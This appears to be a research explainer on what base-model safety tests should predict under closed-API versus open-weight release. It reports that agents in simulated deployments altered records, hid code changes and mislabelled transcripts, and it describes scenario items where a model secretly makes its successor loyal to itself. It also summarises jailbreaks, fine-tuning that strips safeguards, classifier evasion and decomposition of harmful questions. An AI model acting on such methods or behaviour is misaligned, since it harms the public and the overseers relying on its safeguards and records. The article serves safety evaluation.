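# What base-model safety tests should predict: closed-API and open-weight releases compared

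## What must a base-model safety test predict, and why does the form of release matter?

A base-model safety test is a measurement that a developer takes on a large language model before the model has learned to act as an assistant. Developers test this early to find out how safe the finished model will be while they can still change the training data. How good the test is depends on what happens to the model later, and that depends largely on how the developer releases it. A closed-API model stays on the developer's servers and answers questions that users send over the internet, while an open-weight model is released as files that anyone can download, run and alter.

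Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of documents, often finishing with a shorter stretch of better-chosen material, called midtraining. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone declining them. Post-training teaches those habits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that hold what a network has learned) on 500 billion tokens, or word fragments, and midtrained them on 50 billion more. For post-training, they first trained the models to imitate 2.15 million sample conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then used 270,000 pairs of answers to train them to favour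 the better answer in each pair. The imitation step used about 4 billion tokens, under 1% of the number used to train the base model.

A base model has already had most of the training that a finished model gets, so it makes sense to look for signs of trouble there. Some evidence from ordinary skills supports this. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of two model families on a benchmark of real software repairs. After a failed test, the base versions made a valid new edit in 32% and 28% of cases, and the post-trained versions in 64% and 57%. The two versions ran with different software around them, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. But the base models could already do several parts of the job, and post-training seems mostly to have made them do so more consistently.

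### What developers measure on a base model

One kind of safety test counts harmful completions. A base model does not reliably answer requests. Given "explain how to pick a lock", it may well produce a list of similar requests. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrote standard sets of harmful requests as the openings of texts (something like "To pick a lock, begin by") and measured the share that the model continued harmfully. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with conventional pretraining scored 44%. A second model of the same size scored 11% after pretraining on data in which harmful web pages had been rewritten to explain the harm, and to which the researchers had added dialogues where one speaker turns down a harmful request.

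A test can also ask the model to choose between actions. Tice and colleagues used another language model to help write 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing the training of its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the current model's values. The score is how often the model picks the misaligned action, the one its developers would not want. The researchers say this measures an "alignment prior", the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it in a role such as "AI assistant". Their ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text included about 1% of invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. The researchers had written those documents around the same scenarios, but the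 rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of scenarios with no matching documents. The ordinary model's 45% is harder to interpret, because the score is averaged over both orders of the two options, and a model that ignored what the options said would score 50%.

Tests of hazardous knowledge measure which facts a model knows rather than how it behaves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that is close to weapons-relevant knowledge but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, against 25% for guessing, so a model can score well without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a subset of 868 questions that excluded those other models could answer from the options alone. They also used an overlapping subset of 1,076 WMDP-Bio questions,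 for which they never showed the options together and instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation. This second format suits a base model well because it is trained to predict continuations.

### A score has no worth until someone names the outcome

The two models in *Safety Pretraining* scored 44% and 11% as base models, but whether that gap mattered depended on whether they were trained further after safety training. Maini and colleagues gave both models the same safety training and then tested them on standard harmful requests. Both complied with almost none, so the base-model scores had not predicted a difference. The researchers next trained both models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and repeated the test. The conventional model's rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled, while the other model's rose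 only slightly, as the base-model scores would have predicted.

Post-training can even reverse which of two models scores better. Tice and colleagues also trained a version on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. As a base model, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, but after identical post-training it did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a lot of early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, though they did not establish this. A developer who cared about the finished assistant but chose between the two models by their base-model scores would have discarded the one that did better after post-training.

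A difference between base models can also disappear in tests of the finished models. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained four models that differed in when safety-minded text entered pretraining. The base models differed in how often they completed harmful openings under ordinary text generation. But when the researchers used the same generation method and attacked the finished models with jailbreaks (inputs that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse), the timing made no noticeable difference.

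So we can judge a base-model test only against the outcome it is meant to predict, which we call the target outcome. Medical researchers similarly judge a blood marker by how it relates to a later result, such as survival, which they call the endpoint of a trial. Someone must choose the target outcome before anyone can estimate how strongly a metric predicts it, and that estimate requires statistical analysis of many models.

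### What an outsider can do under each form of release

Which outcome a test should predict depends first on who will be able to do what to the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, acknowledges that dividing models into closed and open simplifies a spectrum of access. Four positions on that spectrum are enough to show how an attacker's options grow as access increases.

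| Form of release | What an outsider can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no filters | The prompt | Watch use, close accounts, patch or withdraw the model |
| Hosted model with input and output filters | The prompt, which now has to get past the filters, as does the answer | All of the above, and tighten the filters |
| Hosted model with a fine-tuning API | The prompt, and the examples on which the host trains a private copy | All of the above, and screen the examples |
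| Open weights | The prompt, the weights, the model's internal computations and any software around it | Publish a newer version, while copies of the old one stay in use |

An attacker who can only send prompts still has many options. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no tester can try them all. Filters help because they are separate programs. A prompt that overcomes the model's own refusals may still fail if a filter recognises the request or the harmful output.

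A fine-tuning API falls between closed-API and open-weight release. The customer uploads training examples, the host trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without holding its weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model that was current at the time. The host can inspect the training data, but customers can disguise it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists reliable detection of disguised training data as an unsolved problem.

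An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards instead of having to get past them. Deleting a filter is trivial, and removing the model's refusals is almost as easy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open models, for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Attackers can also cut parts out of the network, merge it with another, or push its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt) in a chosen direction. Access to the weights strengthens prompt attacks too, because some of the best methods for finding jailbreaks use the model's gradients, which can't be calculated without the weights. The *International AI Safety Report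 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use an open model to look for flaws in similar closed ones. Many users of open models will have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, according to the same report, so the worry is about the few who have both.

The form of release matters because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights it has published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released the same year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that the company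 would have no way to add protections or revoke access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a leak of weights has the same effect as publishing them. It advises developers who plan to publish weights to offer the model in hosted form first and monitor what happens.

If someone finds a new jailbreak for a hosted model after release, the developer can respond. A developer can't recall published weights, and attack methods keep improving, so a safety test of an open-weight model has to account for attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a safeguard in an open model counts only if it survives adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove the safeguard.

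### The target outcome, written down

It helps to state this exactly. Let m be a post-trained model and r a form of release. Let A_r be the set of attacks that r makes possible, and let B be the attacker's budget. Each attack a produces some working system a(m), which may be the same model with a clever prompt in front of it or a retrained copy. Let H be a harm score for that system, for instance the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully, which researchers call the attack success rate. Then the target outcome is

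Y_r(m) = the maximum of H(a(m)) over all attacks a in A_r that cost no more than B.

Y_r(m) is the worst that an attacker can get out of the model, given the access the release allows and the resources the attacker has.

One fact follows immediately. Someone who holds the weights can run the model unaltered and type in any prompt that a customer of the hosted version could type. Every attack in A_API is therefore also in A_open, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller:

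Y_open(m) ≥ Y_API(m).

A fine-tuning API falls in between, since it allows prompting and some retraining, while open weights allow any retraining. Filters can widen the gap between API and open-weight releases. If F(m) is the model m behind its filters, and the filters only block text or replace it with something harmless, then Y_API(F(m)) is at most Y_API(m). For open weights, filters don't change the maximum, because the attacker can remove them.

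The inequality compares two releases of the same model, and does not rank a weak open model against a powerful hosted one. It also assumes that the same budget buys the same prompts in either release. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, so an attacker with very little money might be able to query an API but not run the weights. This exception is probably narrow, since anyone may host an open model for others, but a careful estimate of the attacker's budget would account for it.

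Attackers who can modify a model can recover much more of its removed knowledge than attackers limited to prompts. Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open assistant model that answers 70% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and applied eight methods meant to make it forget the biology. The method that best combined forgetting with general usefulness lowered its score to 26%, about what guessing gives. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score only to 28%, while the best of six attacks that tampered with weights or activations raised it to 66%. A developer planning a hosted release could therefore have called the forgetting a success, even though it had nearly failed for an open release.

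In the same experiment, the best prompt attack on the original model, before any forgetting, reached 75%, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%. This is consistent with the rule because an attacker with the weights can use the prompt attack too, so the estimate of Y_open has to take the higher figure. Testers who ran only fine-tuning attacks and reported the result as the worst case would have understated it. Even the higher figure is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour that exists. Che and colleagues stress this for prompt-based testing, and the same logic holds for fine-tuning, where testers can try only some of the possible combinations of data, learning rate and number of steps.

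The definition is useful for open weights only if the budget B is finite. Casper and colleagues observe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. With an unlimited budget, Y_open would therefore approach the ceiling for every model, leaving no differences for a base-model test to predict. Somebody also has to justify the value chosen for B. Zhang argues that developers mostly leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes specifying six things before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Published experiments tend to specify much less. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. That was more than in the earlier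 studies they compared themselves with, but it is still very little for a serious adversary, and Casper and colleagues doubt whether even thousands of steps amount to a real barrier. The main constraint on attackers may instead be data or expertise, but nobody seems to know.

### The candidate outcomes

Four outcomes come out of this as things that a base-model test might reasonably have to predict.

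1. Ordinary behaviour: how the post-trained model treats people who are not attacking it. Every form of release has this outcome.
2. Behaviour under jailbreaks: how often the model gives harmful answers when someone searches for prompts that defeat its refusals. This too applies everywhere, and for a hosted model without a fine-tuning API it is the main route for misuse.
3. Behaviour after benign fine-tuning: how the model acts once a customer or downstream developer has trained it further for a harmless purpose, as with the mathematics problems above. It arises with open weights and with fine-tuning APIs.
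4. Capability after adversarial fine-tuning: what the model can do for someone who has retrained it to be harmful. This is the concern special to open weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include it. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it.

Only the jailbreak and adversarial fine-tuning outcomes fit the formula for Y_r(m) directly. Ordinary use has no attacker to do the maximising, so an average over realistic requests is a better summary than the worst case. Benign fine-tuning is harder to summarise. A hospital or bank that trains a model on its own documents is not trying to break anything, which again favours an average. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that harmless training data also makes an attack exceptionally easy, because the attacker does not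 have to find any dangerous text.

### Propensity and knowledge

The last item in the list is deliberately worded as "capability" rather than "behaviour". A model's propensity is what it tends to do, such as refuse, comply, flatter or deceive. Its knowledge, used loosely here to include skills, is what it could do if its tendencies were different. A model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may still know every step of the procedure. Developers sometimes train a helpful-only version of a model, which complies with every request, so that they can measure its knowledge without refusals interfering.

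Filtering pretraining data can move a model's compliance with harmful requests and its hazardous knowledge in opposite directions. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on only the safest web text, its rate of harmful answers after benign fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model never exposed to harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge instead of compliance. They removed documents on hazardous biology from pretraining, and their models fell to chance level on the questions without visible answer options and did not regain the knowledge through long adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, reviewing this and other work, reach roughly the view that removing a whole scientific domain can build a lasting safeguard, while filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal does not.

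Even knowledge is hard to measure, because a model can have knowledge without showing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that unlearning methods, which try to delete hazardous facts after pretraining, have tended to hide them instead, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought them back. A model can also lack the facts and still be useful to someone who supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. It is debatable how much this adds to the danger, since a person who can find the right passage could often just read it.

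This gives some reason, before looking at any correlations, to expect particular metrics to correlate with particular outcomes. Harmful completions and multiple-choice scenarios measure tendencies, which an attacker can overwrite by retraining the model for a few hundred dollars or less. Missing facts are harder to restore because the attacker has to obtain them first.

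## Which outcome matters when outsiders can only send prompts?

When outsiders can only send prompts, the outcome to predict is usually how often jailbreaks succeed against the post-trained model. An attacker who can't retrain the model has to find an input that gets round its refusals, so the tendencies that a base-model test measures may matter. But jailbreak success can be measured in several ways, and a base-model metric could predict one measurement well and another badly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published claims about which system is safer aren't supported by the attack success rates behind them, because the rates being compared aren't comparable or don't measure the right thing.

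### Which attacks to count

The choice of attack can decide which of two models looks safer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested hosted models on 50 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chosen because safety-trained models refuse them, and counted the correct answers an attacker obtained. With one simple jailbreak method, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 67.3% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42.0%, no more than GPT-4o did when asked directly. With another method, which uses a second model to improve the prompts, Claude answered 65.3% correctly and GPT-4o 70.7%. When each model was scored on the most successful of four jailbreak methods, the results were nearly equal, at 67.3% for Claude and 70.7% for GPT-4o.

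Taking the best of many attacks is closer to the worst-case outcome defined earlier. The figure can only rise as testers add methods, though, so two models are comparable only if they faced the same ones. There are also two ways to take the best. Let s(a, i) be 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request i and 0 if it doesn't, and let there be N requests. Then

best attack for each request = (1/N) × the sum over i of [the maximum of s(a, i) over all a],

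best single attack = the maximum over all a of [(1/N) × the sum over i of s(a, i)].

The first formula never gives a lower result than the second. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, the first formula gives 100% and the second gives 50%. The first suits an attacker who wants one answer and will keep trying, while the second suits someone who needs a long series of answers, as a weapons project would, and wants one method that works for all of them. Researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that works on most requests in a field.

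The number of attempts also matters, because even a small failure rate can add up. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship hosted model, describes a test in which automated attackers read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI reports the pass rate for different values of n. The card also reports on attacks that try to hijack the model through instructions hidden in outside material. Within 15 attempts, an estimated 8.5% of these attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

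Testers must also decide whether to use attacks that the developer already knew about during training. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and Astra refused more of them than the older models did. Part of that gap comes from how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the older models' lower scores are expected, because the attackers had targeted earlier models. To see whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier announcement, gives only a combined figure for jailbreaks that seek help with hacking, of which Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%.

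Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate its strength. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each, and none withstood them. Unfamiliar attacks are also better for judging a base-model metric, because post-training can train a model to refuse nearly all known attacks, whatever its pretraining was like. Differences between base models are more likely to show on attacks that post-training did not cover.

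### Success rates and hours of work

A success rate doesn't measure how hard an attack was to find. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does measure that effort. The institute had experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, and they found one in every system they tested. For two systems released six months apart, the final attacks obtained compliance with 98% of harmful biology requests on the older system and 89% on the newer one. Those rates are similar, but the attack on the older system took an expert 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the attack on the newer one took over seven hours and a new method.

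The number of hours an expert needs to get a harmful answer is probably the better measure of a finished system, but it is a poor target for a base-model metric. Judging a metric takes results from many models, and few developers could spend a day of an expert's time on each of several dozen candidates. The hours also depend on who the expert is, and when experts give up without finding anything, the hours they spent are only a minimum for the hours needed. Developers could instead count the automated attempts needed to get the first harmful answer, which is cheaper but somewhat less realistic.

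Results from the UK AI Security Institute show that much of a model's resistance to jailbreaks has nothing to do with pretraining. For one model, experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests outside biology and five hours for biological ones. The institute attributes differences in safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. Across models from six providers, it found almost no relation between general capability and robustness to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other). A study comparing base models from different companies would therefore mostly pick up differences in what the companies did after pretraining. A fair test of a base-model metric needs models that differ in pretraining but have the same post-training and safeguards.

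### Whether the answer is any use

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give no real help. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its compliance figures may not indicate risk, because they don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some tests therefore grade the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks, has graders look for technical depth, concrete steps and the topics an expert answer would cover. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the next generation of those filters, counts an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

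The jailbreak itself can make an answer worse. Disguising a request in a cipher, for instance, may hide it from a filter, but the model then has to decode the request before it can think about the question. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the loss as

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before it has any safeguards, and J is the share of correct answers among those that a successful jailbreak obtains. The loss can be large. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one disguising attack and 32.3% under another.

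Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and general science questions and keeping the best result from ten ways of asking. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which the stronger models could decode but Haiku could not. Losses were greater on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to comply lost an average of 40%.

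Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. They tested models from only one company and used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous work, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The advice still seems right because the trend is toward smaller losses, so jailbreaks may not stay self-defeating.

Much research on base-model metrics uses small models. A small model may fail to help an attacker because it can't follow a disguised request that a larger model with the same pretraining data might follow easily. Filtering the pretraining data creates another problem, because a model that lacks hazardous facts may comply readily but get the answer wrong. Testers can deal with both problems by recording the share of attacks the model complies with and the share of those answers that are correct. The product of the two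 is the share of attacks that obtain something usable. A base-model test of tendencies should mainly predict the compliance rate, and a test of knowledge should mainly predict how often the answers are correct.

### The model behind its filters

All of this describes attacks on the model alone, but a hosted model usually has other defences around it. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card left out the company's production safeguards, and OpenAI says there that the tests measure only "one layer of robustness". The other layers it names in its announcement are classifiers that act as filters and later review of accounts to find and stop misuse.

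Suppose, as an invented example, that models from two pretraining recipes comply with 40% and 20% of jailbreak attempts, and that both run behind filters that miss 5% of attempts. If the model and the filters fail independently, 2% of attempts get through both for the first model (0.40 × 0.05) and 1% for the second (0.20 × 0.05). The second recipe still halves the risk, but the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to one. At 5% significance and 80% power, a tester would need about 80 attempts on each model to tell 40% from 20%, and about 2,300 to tell 2% from 1%.

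In practice the failures are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that face the same input. If the layers fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

share that gets through both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With ρ = 0 this is simple multiplication. The table applies it to the example.

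| How the failures overlap | Model that complies with 40% | Model that complies with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 2% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| The model complies with everything the filters miss | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the better recipe halves the bare model's compliance but makes no difference to the deployed system. The deployed result is 5% times the model's compliance rate on the attempts that the filters miss. The base model can still influence that rate, but its average compliance over all attempts, which testers normally report, may be a poor guide to it. A heavily disguised request, for example, may get past the filters because it is hard to read, for the model as well. In that case, even less gets through than multiplying 5% by the average compliance would suggest.

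Failures overlap partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, regardless of the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly safety-trained open model, and ran automated attacks on 100 harmful requests. When they attacked the undefended model twice, success on individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between the runs. No pair of safeguards had failures noticeably more correlated than that, and for pairs that did not include the dedicated classifier, the difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the association. These correlations can't be used directly in the formula, because it assumes that both layers see the same prompt and the attack wrote new prompts for each safeguard. But when the researchers attacked the safeguards stacked together, more requests got through than the product of the separate failure rates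 predicted, in every comparison precise enough to detect a difference. The experiment used old, small models, so its results are weak evidence about a current hosted system.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a similar problem from long before language models. Knight and Leveson measured how the assumption of independent failures broke down in multi-version programming, where several versions of a program back each other up. With language models, an attacker can also search deliberately for the shared weakness. The 5% in the example also varies with the attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the dedicated classifier cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but let 19% through when a different kind of attack used a thirtieth of the search effort.

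Some combinations of layers do better. Cunningham and colleagues compared a separate classifier with a linear probe, a detector that reads the protected model's internal activations and needs very little compute. The probe's judgments correlated less with the classifier's than a second classifier's did, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. Their final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the classifier for a joint decision. It would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Because the probe reads the model's internals, a change in pretraining could alter the filter as well as the model's refusals.

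Cunningham and colleagues tested successive versions by paying people to find one attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight.

| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
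| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid test, but outside experts found some |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The last row represents an estimated 1,736 hours of work. It is the best result in the table, but it rests on a single discovery. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, one in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest system's 0.019. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. A base-model metric could hardly show a correlation with an outcome this rare.

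In the same experiments, the oldest filter system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the next one protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model affected the comparison much, and they cite the earlier Anthropic work as evidence that a system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its classifiers. If they are right, a base-model test can predict little about how such a system performs on the topics its filters cover.

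When an attack gets nearly every query past the filters, the model's own refusals are the main defence left during the conversation, so the bare model's compliance rate is close to the whole system's. Zhu and colleagues tried an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking on three models behind Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The method finds text that misleads the classifier while leaving the question intact. Between 92% and 100% of the queries went unblocked, and the models lost less than 5% of their normal scores. An unblocked query doesn't always produce a harmful answer, because the model may still refuse.

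The bare model also matters wherever the filters don't cover. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers may design extra monitoring for one category of misuse, such as biology, and leave others much more exposed. Some customers also get access through interfaces without all the filters. So the best jailbreak outcome for a base-model metric to predict is probably how often the post-trained model itself gives usable harmful answers, measured on unfamiliar attacks and, for filtered topics, on attacks that get past the filters. Developers still need to test the complete system to decide whether the hosted product is safe enough to release.

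### Misuse spread over many requests

An attacker may never need to send a harmful request. Brown and colleagues cite the man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A test that scores one request at a time would rate such questions harmless.

To measure this kind of misuse, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and strong models would refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept the 50 on biology described earlier. They had a small open model without strong safeguards divide each question into harmless-looking parts, put those parts to a strong hosted model and combine the replies. The attacker could make 12 calls to the strong model for each question. The relevant quantity is uplift, the share of questions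 the attacker gets right with the strong model's help minus the share the small model gets right alone.

GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. The best of the four ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46.7% under its best jailbreak and 46.0% when the researchers divided the questions. GPT-5 therefore looks much safer than Claude under jailbreaks but does slightly worse on divided questions. The questions are multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, and picking an option is very different from carrying out a project. Even so, a base-model metric that predicted jailbreak success perfectly could still lead someone to choose the wrong model for this threat.

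Refusals have some effect here. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the separate parts, and the attack worked better on models that answered more of them. But a model that refused every harmless-looking part would be useless to ordinary students and scientists. A strong model contributes mainly knowledge and skill to this attack, so a base-model test of hazardous knowledge is more likely to predict the result than a test of harmful completions.

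The host's one advantage is that it can look at everything an account has asked. Brown and colleagues measured detectors by how often they ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where chance gives 50%. An ordinary safety classifier scored 71% on jailbreak prompts and 60% on the parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 89% and 76%. The researchers then kept each user's most suspicious prompts and asked a larger model to judge them together, which raised the larger model's score from 71% to 86%. An attacker can still make detection harder by mixing in many innocent requests or by changing accounts. OpenAI says that for Astra it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and widened the context it monitors for high-risk users.

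## When should the target be ordinary behaviour, with no attacker?

Ordinary behaviour is the right target when the model itself causes harm while working for an honest user. The model might deceive the user, cheat on the task or try to gain power. Anthropic looked for such failures in simulated deployments and reports that some agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts. A model can also cause harm through carelessness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for a patient's dose of a diabetes drug to be raised but doesn't give the new dose. One small open model guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order with it.

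A jailbreak score doesn't measure ordinary behaviour, because jailbreak tests count how often a model complies with harmful requests, and here the request is legitimate. Refusing can be the harmful choice, as Plaut points out for a request to send firefighters to a fire. All four open models in that study had safety training from their developers, but on a set of mostly legitimate tasks they averaged only 1.39 to 1.74 on a safety scale from 0 to 3, as graded by another model. A fine-tuning score doesn't measure ordinary behaviour either, because it measures what someone could turn the model into, and an honest user gets the model as it is.

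Let D be the mix of requests that honest users send, and let h(m, x) be the harm that model m does in handling request x. Then the target outcome is

Y_ordinary(m) = the average of h(m, x) over requests x drawn from D.

The formula includes no attack or attacker's budget, so the outcome applies to both hosted and open models. How a model is released still affects what the developer knows about D, since companies that build on open weights choose their own tools and instructions. The harm score has to reflect severity as well as frequency. A serious failure in one task out of 10,000 would probably not appear in a test of 500 tasks, but it would happen about 100 times in a million tasks.

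### Which pretraining differences survive post-training

Tice and colleagues tested whether a difference between base models carries over to the ordinary behaviour of the finished models. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Three were introduced earlier: one trained on ordinary web text, one trained on that text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, and one trained on that text plus invented documents about badly behaved ones. For the fourth, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described robots and other thinking machines negatively, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. All four then had the same post-training.

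The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that had matching invented documents. A system prompt is an instruction that whoever deploys a model places before the conversation.

| What the model read about AI | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | Post-trained, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
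| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 12% | 9% |

The benefit of aligned examples lasted best. Without a system prompt, the gap between the model trained on them and the ordinary model shrank from 36 percentage points before post-training to 22 after it. The benefit of removing AI text shrank from 14 points to 4. Results were similar on 1,503 textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the gap for aligned examples shrank from 34 points to 20 and the gap for removal from 18 to 5.

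Post-training made the model with aligned examples slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to their post-training safety data, which dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests, while their questions were about deception and power-seeking. If they are right, we can't rely on safety training aimed at jailbreaks to improve ordinary behaviour too.

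The earlier reversal, where the model trained on misaligned examples ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, depended on when those examples appeared in training. In two other versions, the misaligned documents appeared only in midtraining or only in a final stretch of one billion tokens after it. Those base models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, respectively. After post-training, the rates fell to 45% and 46%, still above the ordinary model's 35%. The researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

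Across all eleven versions in the study, the base-model rate correlates at about 0.9 with the post-trained rate, but most of that correlation comes from the large gaps between models trained on aligned documents and models that weren't. The six versions trained on aligned documents ranged from 1% to 9% as base models and from 12% to 24% after post-training, with almost no correlation between the two rates. A developer choosing among the good recipes after ruling out the bad ones would therefore have learned almost nothing from the base score. This could change with more data, since there were only six such models, with one training run each.

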